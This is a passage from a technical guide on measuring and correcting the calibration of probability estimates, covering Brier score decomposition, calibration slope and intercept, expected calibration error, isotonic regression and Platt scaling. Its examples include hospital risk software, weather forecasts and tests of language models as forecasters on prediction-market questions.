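|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.00600 | 0.6 × 0.14² = 0.01176 |
| 50% | 0.3 × 0² = 0 | 0.3 × 0.16² = 0.00768 |
| 90% | 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.00400 | 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.01296 |
| Total | 0.0100 | 0.0324 |

The outcome variance is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244, so the software's score is 0.0100 − 0.0324 + 0.2244 = 0.202. The constant program has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its score equals the outcome variance, 0.2244.

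Replacing the three stated risks with the observed rates would remove the miscalibration and lower the score to 0.192. Any further improvement would require the software to better separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

A system can have useful resolution and still score worse than a constant forecast. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, including those from the European weather centre's ensemble of 52 parallel simulations. The ensemble's miscalibration (0.066) exceeded its resolution (0.044), so its Brier score of 0.266 was worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the season's actual rain frequency every day. Nobody knew that frequency in advance, but a reference forecast based on past weather also scored better than the ensemble, at 0.234.

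### Calibration intercept and slope

With only a few hundred cases, or when every case has a different stated risk, it helps to summarize the diagram in two numbers. The usual method fits a logistic regression with the stated risk as its only input:

log-odds of the event = intercept + slope × log-odds of the stated risk.

For a well-calibrated system, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. The table gives the event rates that other values imply.

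| Fault | Intercept | Slope | Rate at stated 10% | Rate at stated 50% | Rate at stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | −0.69 | 1 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| Too low | 0.69 | 1 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| Too extreme | 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Too timid | 0 | 2 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

An intercept of −0.69 with a slope of 1 means the actual odds are half the stated odds at every level of risk. A slope of 0.5 with an intercept of 0 means the actual log-odds are half the stated log-odds, so risks stated above 50% turn out to be lower than stated, and risks stated below 50% turn out to be higher.

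In the heart failure example, the fitted slope is 0.55, so the stated risks are much too extreme. If the hospital estimates the slope and intercept together, it gets an intercept of −0.13. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates them this way and interprets a negative intercept as a sign that risks are too high overall. That would be wrong here, because the stated risks average 30%, below the event rate of 34%. When the slope isn't 1, the intercept from the joint fit describes calibration only at a stated risk of 50%.

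To test whether the stated risks are too high or too low overall, the hospital should fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept. This gives 0.28, which correctly indicates that the stated risks are too low on average. The hospital should also check which sign convention a supplier uses, because *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a positive intercept as overestimation, the opposite of the usual reading.

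Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain, developed with data from 18 European and American centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63). The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the original data (31%), so comparing base rates alone would have suggested that the model underestimated risk. Overfitting often causes a slope below 1, because the model learns chance patterns in its training data and then makes predictions that are too extreme for new patients.

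Neither number proves that a system is calibrated. For example, a system that doubles everyone's odds still has a slope of exactly 1. Stevens and Poppe, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, found that 30 of the 40 papers they examined that used the slope explicitly treated it as a measure of calibration.

A system can have an ideal intercept and slope and still make errors that only the diagram shows. Suppose it states a risk of 10% for 200 patients, 50% for 400 and 90% for 200, and the observed rates are 18%, 42% and 98%. All three stated risks are wrong by eight percentage points, but the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 because the errors at the two ends balance the error in the middle.

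Medical papers often report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead. It sorts patients into groups by stated risk and produces a single p-value for the disagreement between stated and observed rates. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because the p-value doesn't indicate the size or direction of the errors, and because the test often misses real miscalibration. A poorly calibrated model can easily pass at a small hospital because there are too few patients to detect its errors.

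### Why the expected calibration error misleads

The ECE is the most common calibration measure in machine learning, partly because it's a single number and easy to compute. It works well in the heart failure example because there are only three stated risks, with many patients at each. Most systems produce many different values, so the analyst first has to sort them into bins, usually 10 or 15 of equal width.

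The result depends on the bins. Dai and Wang computed the ECE of the same GPT-5.2 answers in several ways:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.082 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 |
| 10 with equal numbers of answers | 0.051 |

A supplier could halve its published error by choosing the last method instead of the third, without changing any answers. Reliability diagrams also depend on the choice of method. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew one for another of the Niamey rain forecasts using 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three versions looked very different.

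Wide bins can hide errors because opposite errors cancel. If the hospital put all 1,000 patients into one bin, the ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, the difference between 30% and 34%. The problem is worst for small risks. Suppose half the patients in a bin from 0% to 10% have a stated risk of 2% and a real risk of 6%, and the other half have a stated risk of 8% and a real risk of 4%. The stated and real risks both average 5%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the system ranks the two halves in the wrong order.

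Narrow bins cause the opposite error, because chance differences count as miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system assigns a 5% risk to 20 patients, a 15% risk to another 20, and so on up to 95%. Few groups will match their stated risk exactly, and the gaps can't cancel out because the ECE ignores their direction. The system's ECE would average about 0.07, nearly as high as the 0.08 of the badly miscalibrated heart failure software. With 2,000 patients instead of 200, it would average about 0.02.

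Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same bias with realistic confidence scores. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model with scores like an image classifier's, computed its ECE on a million samples of 200 cases each, and got values consistently well above zero. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so comparing systems on a small sample puts the best-calibrated ones at a disadvantage.

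Coarse probabilities also make binning difficult. If a language model outputs 90%, 95% or 100% for most of its answers, nearly all of them fall into the top one or two of ten bins. The other bins are empty or hold only a handful of answers, and a small shift in a boundary can move hundreds of answers between bins.

To reduce these problems, Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases. They also recommend either using an estimator that subtracts the part of the error due to chance or choosing the largest number of bins for which the observed rates still rise from each bin to the next. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides an interval for a version of the measure based on squared gaps.

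*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by using separate data to learn the errors and to measure them. The hospital could similarly work out the observed rate for each stated risk in half of its patients, replace the stated risks in the other half with those rates, and see how much the Brier score improves. If the first half produced poor estimates of the rates, the improvement would be too small, so this method tends to understate miscalibration.

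### Distinct values and never-decreasing curves

When a system uses only a few values, the simplest solution is to treat each distinct value as its own group instead of binning, as in the heart failure example. The diagram for a model that writes 21 different numbers needs at most 21 points, and rare values can stay in the plot with wide intervals.

When nearly every case has its own value, the analyst can fit a curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated risk rises. It starts with the observed rate at each stated value, in ascending order. Whenever a rate is lower than the one before it, the method pools the two groups and gives both their combined rate, and it repeats this until no rate is lower than its predecessor. Here is an example with 100 patients at each stated risk:

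| Stated risk | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 8% | 24% | 18% | 45% |
| After pooling | 8% | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The fall from 24% to 18% is probably due to chance, and pooling replaces both with 42 events in 200 patients, or 21%. The data determine which groups to pool, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the bins. For the European ensemble in Niamey, the method pooled all forecasts from 17% to 38% and all those from 40% to 81%. It rained 12.5% of the time after forecasts in the first group and 48% of the time after those in the second, so a forecast of 80% indicated no higher chance of rain than one of 40%.

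In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, these curves were closer to the true rates than binned diagrams were at every sample size they tried. The curves can also be drawn with consistency bands. To produce the bands, the software repeatedly simulates outcomes as if the stated risks were right, fits a new curve each time and records the range of the curves.

The method assumes that higher stated risks go with higher event rates. If a system got part of its scale backwards, the curve would be flat there and hide the reversal, so it's best to check a few raw event rates as well. The curve is also computed from the same outcomes used to judge the system, so even a perfectly calibrated system will look slightly miscalibrated in a small sample.

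Any calibration measure is best reported with a proper score such as the Brier score, because calibration measures don't assess how well a system distinguishes high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### Errors hidden in subgroups

A reliability diagram doesn't show errors that cancel out among patients given the same risk. In the heart failure example, half of the 300 patients given a 50% risk returned, so their point is on the diagonal. But suppose that 150 of them live alone, and that 105 of those returned, compared with 45 of the other 150. The real risks are then 70% for patients who live alone and 30% for the others.

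This error is larger than all the miscalibration in the diagram. Stating 70% and 30% for these patients would lower the overall Brier score by 0.3 × 0.2², or 0.012, while correcting the errors at 10% and 90% would lower it by 0.010. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call such a loss the grouping term. Adjusting the stated numbers can't reduce it, because any rule that changes 50% changes it for both groups, and the software needs data on who lives alone to separate them.

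Van Calster and colleagues describe full agreement for every combination of characteristics as utopian. A hospital can more realistically test a few groups that it chooses in advance, such as those who might suffer most from a wrong estimate. The malnutrition study tested its model separately by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type.

Each extra group also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level and the software is perfectly calibrated in all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look miscalibrated. The malnutrition study corrected for this with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The stricter threshold makes real miscalibration harder to detect, especially in small groups, and a minority with only 40 patients in the data may be too small to test.

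### How many outcomes the check needs

Suppose a system states 70% and the hospital wants to detect an error of one percentage point. With *n* outcomes, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/*n*). For a one-point gap to equal two standard errors,

*n* = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01² = 8,400.

Larger errors take far fewer outcomes:

| Error at a stated 70% | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 84 |
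| 5 points | 336 |
| 2 points | 2,100 |
| 1 point | 8,400 |

With 8,400 outcomes, a true error of one percentage point will go undetected about half the time, because the observed gap will fall below two standard errors by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the error requires about 17,000 outcomes. Both counts include only cases with a stated risk of 70%. If the system gives that estimate to one patient in 20, the hospital needs 168,000 patients to get 8,400 such cases.

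Checking a whole curve is easier if the hospital accepts larger errors. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated studies of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed the model was perfectly calibrated and drew 100 calibration curves for each sample size.

| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the curves |
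|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

With only 100 patients, the curves ranged from about 0% to 30% for people with a stated risk below 5%. Common rules of thumb are to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate the slope, and at least 200 of each to draw a curve. Riley and colleagues consider these a starting point at best. They calculate that this model needs 949 patients for a reasonably precise slope, and they find doubling that number hard to justify because it would narrow the spread only slightly. The required number depends on the model and is higher when the stated risks are close together.

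A hospital can run the same simulation before it collects any outcomes. It takes the stated risks of its own patients, generates outcomes at random as if those risks were right, draws the curve and repeats this 100 times. If the curves differ by 20 percentage points around the threshold for treatment, the planned study is too small to be useful.

All these numbers are reliable only if the cases are independent. Five hundred forecasts about American politics in 2025 might all depend on who won the 2024 election, in which case they provide much less evidence than 500 independent forecasts would. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this dependence rewards gambling. A forecaster who picks one candidate and bases every forecast on that guess has an even chance of an excellent score that a cautious forecaster can't match.

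### Selected outcomes

A large sample can still mislead if it leaves out certain outcomes. A bank learns whether applicants default only if it lends to them. Suppose its staff turn down applicants who seem unreliable in an interview, and the software has no data from the interview. Among the applicants who get loans, those with a stated risk of 10% will default less than 10% of the time, so the software will appear to overstate risk even if its estimates were accurate for the full group of applicants.

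Incomplete follow-up also distorts the observed event rate. Suppose 1,000 people have a ten-year risk of 20%, and 40 have had the event after two years. Those 40 are the only people whose ten-year outcome is known, so an analyst who counts only known outcomes will find an event rate of 100%. Counting the other 960 as free of the event gives a rate of 4%.

The same mistake occurs in tests of language models on forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of questions that had been settled by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could have been settled by then only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had been settled early in this way, and in another set at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. They recommend including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed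 by the date of the test.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can also contain clues to their answers, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. In one set of such yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers could use these clues to answer over 80% correctly.

### Actions taken on the warning

When people act on a stated risk, the outcomes no longer show what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose the software gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk of returning to hospital, and weekly visits from a nurse halve that risk. If 30 patients return, the software appears to have overstated the risk by 30 percentage points, even though its estimates were correct for patients who received no visits.

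Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If doctors withhold an intensive treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients will do worse, and the records will seem to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk after its introduction. It also proves that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction does not improve treatment decisions. If outcomes still match the same stated risks, decisions based on those risks haven't changed patients' outcomes.

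The cleanest solution is to record the system's estimates for a while without showing them to the staff. If the system is already in use, the hospital should at least record who received which treatment, and have the developer specify whether the stated risk assumes usual care or no treatment.

### Leaked answers

Testing a system on past cases saves years of waiting, but the system must not have access to the answers. In hospital records, an antibiotic prescription can reveal the infection that the software is supposed to predict if a doctor wrote it after making the diagnosis. Later corrections to the data can also reveal answers. In 2002, Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer contain the original figures that investors saw.

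Language models are harder to check because they may have read about the outcome during training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts inflation from a 2021 statement by the American central bank. If the model's training text includes commentary from 2022, it can recall that inflation rose. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that restricting a test to information from before a certain date doesn't remove what the model has stored in its weights.

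One way to test whether a model has memorized outcomes is to give it only the date and ask for the outcome. Accuracy above chance suggests memorization but does not prove it, because a model may predict well from earlier trends.

A model's published training cutoff doesn't reliably rule out that it already knows about later events. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. It might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that the supplier hasn't since added newer information to the model's standing instructions.

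Search tools can leak answers even when those answers aren't in the model's training data. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. One result dated 14 January mentioned the prize. In a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute appeared prominently, presumably because the search engine uses people's later searches to rank old pages.

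The most reliable test is to collect estimates for events that haven't happened yet, store them with a date, and later compare them with what happened. For a one-year risk this takes more than a year, and by then the supplier may well have replaced the model.

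## How well current systems match outcomes, and correcting those that do not

Prediction markets are a convenient source of outcomes for testing forecasters. Traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so each question comes with written rules, a closing date and a price that reflects the traders' estimate of the event's probability. Most of the recent tests of language models as forecasters take at least some questions from these markets.

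### Language models forecasting real events

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. The questions all resolved in October and November 2025, after the stated end of the models' training data. The answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so stating 40% every time would give a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that, with 0.227. The other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433, and GPT-5.2 came last.

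GPT-5.2's score on this benchmark, KalshiBench, is probably an artefact of the mix-up described earlier between confidence in an answer and the chance of an event. The prompt called for a yes or no, and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, yet 65% of its answers were right. If its figures had been chances of "yes", it would have answered "yes" to nearly every question and been right about 40% of the time. It seems to have answered "no" to many questions and then given its confidence in "no". If it answered "no, 96%" and the question resolved as "no", the squared error should be 0.04², or 0.0016, but the benchmark would record 0.96², or 0.92.

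DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 also gave suspiciously few figures below 50%. It is safer to compare the models by their confidence in the answer they chose:

| Model | Average confidence | Answers right | Wrong when over 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 32% |

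All five were still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out. Nel suggests that long reasoning raises a model's confidence more than its accuracy. The three models he describes as reasoning-enhanced do have the largest gaps here, but five models from five companies aren't enough to show whether he is right.

A larger study found that some models did slightly better than the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 questions from the market Polymarket, about half of which resolved after June 2025. The models were given only the question and could not search. On the later half, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while stating the base rate every time scored 0.216. Of two older Qwen models, the larger scored 0.210, indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller did worse, at 0.234.

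Li and colleagues also split the Brier score for Opus into its parts. On the later questions, miscalibration was 0.012, resolution was 0.034 and the outcome variance was 0.215. Perfectly recalibrating the stated probabilities would therefore lower the score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Most of the remaining error comes from a lack of information about each question, which recalibration cannot fix.

The study treats every question that resolved after June 2025 as new to the models, but three of the four Claude models have later training cutoffs. Sonnet 4.6's cutoff is January 2026, and at least 480 of its 1,152 "new" questions had resolved before then. Those questions should not have been counted as new, though Sonnet 4.6 may not have benefited from its later cutoff, since it scored no better than the others.

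*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) found clear overconfidence on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.146 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.104. The human crowd's average forecast scored 0.061.

### A system that hedges

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that seems to have the opposite fault. Ten copies of a language model search the news independently, and each makes a forecast. A supervising copy looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to resolve them. The last step moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because the developers found that language models hedge. In their example, a model gives 60% when the true chance is 85%.

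On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on datasets such as economic statistics, the system scored 0.1076 (lower is better). The median forecast of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.1110, and the difference could easily be due to chance. On 1,610 harder forecasts about events traded on a prediction market, the system scored 0.1258, and the market price did better with 0.1106.

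The developers ran these tests themselves, and most of the tests used events that had already happened, so the search results could have revealed the answers. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of them did. When they replaced the forecasts for the most suspicious questions with 50%, the Brier score rose by less than 1%, so leaks probably don't explain the result. They also ran the system on open markets in August 2025. On the 64 that closed within days, the system's Brier score was 0.1002 and the market price's was 0.1111, but 64 questions are too few to show which is more accurate.

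In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler system on newer questions. They gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. A single run per question scored 0.1517, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1417, an improvement of 6.6%.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies that found overconfidence and the one that found hedging used their models very differently.

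| Study | Information | Runs averaged | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | Question and rules | 1 | Overconfident |
| Dai and colleagues | Question and rules | 1 | Overconfident |
| Alur and colleagues | News search | 10 | Too close to 50% |
| Yuan and colleagues | News search | 1 | Moving away from 50% made the score slightly worse |

Search changes how confident a forecaster should be. Without news, a model has little information about next month's events and should mostly stay near the base rate, so a forecast of 90% is usually too high. With news, many questions are nearly decided. If a company has announced that it will release a product next week, 85% is too low. A model that often answers 85% can therefore look overconfident in a study without search and underconfident in a study with it. On the 64 closed markets, the AIA Forecaster without search scored 0.3609. Answering 50% every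 time would have scored 0.25, so the system must have been confidently wrong quite often.

Averaging also moves forecasts towards the middle. If four runs give 95% and a fifth, which missed an important article, gives 20%, the average is 80%. The average is usually more accurate than a single run, but it can still be less extreme than the combined evidence justifies. The shift isn't always large enough to cause hedging, though. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B, its ECE fell only from 0.111 to 0.097.

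How the question is asked probably matters too, because Kumaran found that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to its answer, and Nel's prompt asked for the answer first.

None of these studies varied all three things separately, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The developers' own explanations are weaker. Alur and colleagues suspect training on human feedback makes models hedge, while Nel suspects it makes them overconfident. Anyone who uses such a system has to measure the direction of the error in their exact setup.

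### Language models scoring individuals

Banks and employers are more interested in scoring people than in forecasting news. The standard early study is Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. They used American census records to describe 160,000 people, with ten facts about each, such as age, and asked 17 models whether each person earned over $50,000 a year. They asked once as a multiple-choice question, reading the probabilities the model gave to the answer tokens, and once by requesting a numerical probability.

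| Model | ECE, lettered | ECE, number | AUROC, lettered | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (chat version) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (chat version) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B (chat version) | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The language models ranked people well by their chance of having a high income without any training on the census data, but most of their probabilities were far off. When the question had lettered answers, the chat version of Gemma 7B gave almost everyone a high chance of a high income, yet it still had an AUROC of 0.84. A conventional model trained on 1.5 million census records had an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE that rounds to zero, so a bank with plenty of its own data has little reason to use a language model for risk estimates.

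The lettered answers were underconfident before chat training and overconfident after it. The raw version of Llama 3 70B gave estimates too close to 50%, and its confidence was on average 7 percentage points below its accuracy. The chat version was 22 points overconfident. Both had an AUROC of 0.86, so chat training changed the scale of the estimates without improving their ranking.

Cruz and colleagues also found that errors differed by group. Among people with the same real chance of a high income, the chat version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 17 percentage points lower than those it gave Asian people. A single correction for the whole population would not remove this gap.

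These models are now old, and income is an easy subject for a system that has read a lot about jobs and wages. A good result on one kind of case is weak evidence about another. In the later test by Gao and colleagues on hospital patients, described earlier, both kinds of number were almost useless for ranking patients.

### Deployed tools with a skewed scale

Conventional tools can also be mis-scaled, even when experts build them from good data. In 2013, American heart associations published equations for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and their guidelines tied statin use to the result. *Accuracy of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk Equation in a Large Contemporary, Multiethnic Population* (Rana and colleagues, 2016) checked the equations against five years of records on 307,591 Californians without diabetes.

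| Predicted five-year risk | Observed five-year rate |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 0.20% |
| 2.5% to 3.74% | 0.65% |
| 3.75% to 4.99% | 0.90% |
| 5% or more | 1.85% |

The observed rates rose with the predictions, and the AUROC was 0.74, but in the two middle groups the predicted risk was about four or more times the observed rate. Some patients began treatment during the five years, which may explain part of the gap. The equations also came from older studies, and heart disease had become less common since. In 2023 the American Heart Association published new equations, called PREVENT, which use more recent data, leave out race and include kidney function.

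Stated probabilities are sometimes skewed because of how users react to mistakes. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the American broadcaster's stated chances of rain with the weather from 2004 to 2006. When the channel forecast a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time, while short-range forecasts in the middle of the scale matched outcomes much better. A likely reason is that unexpected rain bothers viewers more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. Someone who knows about the bias can recalibrate the forecast by reading "20%" as "5%".

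### Platt scaling

**Platt scaling** corrects stated probabilities with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × stated log-odds.

This is the line that gave the calibration intercept and slope in the previous section, now applied to new cases. The steps are:

1. Collect past stated risks and their outcomes, from cases that the developer did not use to build the system.
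2. Replace any 0% or 100% with a value such as 0.5% or 99.5%, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite.
3. Convert the stated risks to log-odds and fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on them, which gives *a* and *b*.
4. Put each new stated risk through the formula and convert the result back to a probability.
5. Check the corrected risks on further cases that played no part in the fit.

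For the hospital's heart failure software, whose risk estimates were 10%, 50% or 90%, *a* was −0.13 and *b* was 0.55. A stated risk of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so the corrected log-odds are −0.13 + 0.55 × 2.20 = 1.08, which is a risk of 75%. The observed rate was 70%.

Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs less data than most methods, but a small sample still leaves the slope uncertain. With the hospital's 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.45 to 0.65. With 100 similar patients, it would run from about 0.24 to 0.86, so the hospital would know that the risks were too extreme but not by how much.

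A hospital with few outcomes can keep the slope at 1 and estimate only a shift. That works if the risks are all too high or all too low by a similar amount. Here it would barely improve the Brier score, from 0.2020 to 0.2015. The best shift, 0.28, helps by moving 10% up to 13%, but it also moves 50% to 57% and 90% to 92%, in the wrong direction.

People use the same name for more than one method. Dai and colleagues' version uses the stated probability in the formula instead of its log-odds, so a buyer should ask a supplier for the formula as well as the name.

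### Isotonic recalibration

Platt scaling can't correct forecasts like the Weather Channel's, which were far too high at 20% and roughly right in the middle of the range. Isotonic regression, which the previous section used to draw reliability diagrams, can correct them because it assumes only that higher stated risks go with higher real ones. The user replaces each stated risk with the pooled rate from the fitted curve.

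The method can merge different risk estimates into one. In the earlier example, it gave patients with stated risks of 20% and 30% the same corrected risk of 21%. A user can no longer distinguish them, even if patients at 30% actually have a higher risk. A system that produces 20 different values may have only six or seven left after the correction. Platt scaling keeps different values distinct and in the same order, as long as *b* is positive.

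Isotonic regression is also prone to error at the ends of the scale. If 30 patients have a stated risk of 1% and none has the event, the corrected risk is 0%, even though that result is compatible with a real risk of nearly 10%. Users can avoid this by setting a minimum risk for such groups or merging them with neighbouring groups.

Isotonic regression needs more outcomes than Platt scaling because the data determine the whole curve. Dai and colleagues fitted both corrections on 1,917 questions. For Claude Sonnet 4, both lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, and the ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.034 with their version of Platt scaling and to 0.038 with isotonic regression. Alur and colleagues tested both on 498 ForecastBench questions, fitting the correction for each question on all the others. The Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1071 with Platt scaling and to 0.1097 with isotonic regression.

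### One factor, two opposite results

The AIA Forecaster uses fixed values of *a* and *b* instead of fitting a line to its own past forecasts, because its developers wanted to avoid tailoring it to the benchmark. It sets *a* to 0 and *b* to the square root of 3 (about 1.73), a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combining the forecasts of several experts. This correction turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 95% into 99.4%, and lowers forecasts below 50% symmetrically.

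On the 498 questions, applying the correction factor lowered the Brier score of the ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076, an improvement of 5.6%. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same factor to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542, which is 1.7% worse. The two teams share members.

The studies differ most obviously in their averaging. The first team stretched averages of ten forecasts, and such averages tend to be too close to 50%. The second paper calls its forecasts averages in one place, but the score of 0.1517 is for single runs. The models and questions also differed. Yuan and colleagues report no test of whether the deterioration could be due to chance.

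The deterioration also does not show that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. Its forecasts may have been calibrated or even slightly underconfident, and the factor of 1.73 may have been too large. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the factor would have moved every 70% to 81%, adding about 0.013 to the Brier score on those questions, and every 90% to 98%, adding about 0.006. The actual increase was 0.0025 on average. As a rough guide, the factor lowers the Brier score only if the true calibration slope is above about 1.3.

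The heart failure software has a slope of 0.55, so the factor makes it considerably worse:

| Correction | 10% becomes | 50% becomes | 90% becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.202 |
| Factor of 1.73 | 2% | 50% | 98% | 0.219 |
| Fitted Platt scaling | 21% | 47% | 75% | 0.193 |
| Observed rates | 20% | 50% | 70% | 0.192 |

For the patients given a 10% risk, the factor lowers the estimate to 2%, although 20% of them returned to hospital. Isotonic regression also produces the last row, because the observed rates already rise from group to group. The two fitted corrections look slightly better in this table than they would on new patients, because they were fitted and scored on the same 1,000 patients.

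A hospital that had read only about the AIA Forecaster's success might well have chosen the factor, which pushes risks away from the middle. If it had estimated the slope first, it would have found that its risks needed to be pulled towards the middle instead.

### Training for calibration

A developer can also train a model to state better probabilities in the first place. Usually, the model forecasts events with known outcomes, and the training rewards it according to a proper score such as the Brier score, so it gradually learns to state honest probabilities.

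Dai and colleagues propose correcting a model's forecasts with a small second model, which they call the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. It takes the question and the first model's forecast, and produces a range of plausible probabilities with a weight for each. The weighted average is the corrected forecast, and the spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is. The calibrator can't learn the spread from outcomes alone, because a narrow range around 60% and a wide one from 30% to 90% can both average 60%, and they would then get the same score. It therefore also learns from how much human forecasters disagreed with one another, or how much the market price moved.

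The calibrator can work with any supplier's model because it needs only the written forecast. It can also improve the ranking, since it can assign different corrected probabilities to two questions with the same stated probability. For Claude Sonnet 4, the AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.742 and the Brier score fell to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for the two simpler corrections. For most users, that improvement probably doesn't justify collecting 7,824 training questions with human forecasts.

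Yuan and colleagues trained a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its reasoning and its forecasts on related questions. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but only by 2.7% without the reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from the reasoning, which methods that adjust only the numbers can't use. The trained model's advantage over the simple average of ten runs could be due to chance.

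### When a correction stops working

A correction fitted on one set of questions can make estimates worse on another. Dai and colleagues fitted their corrections on questions from Polymarket and the forecasting website Metaculus, and also tested them on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. The second row gives results for a version of that model that other researchers had trained on 5,120 forecasting questions.

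| Version | Brier, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Brier, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Trained to forecast | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

All four methods helped on questions like those used to fit them. On questions from Kalshi, only the calibrator helped, and the other three made the model's estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected. The calibrator's developers ran this test, so an independent repetition would be useful. But the failure of the three simpler methods is plausible, because they apply one rule to all questions and cannot detect when the questions have changed.

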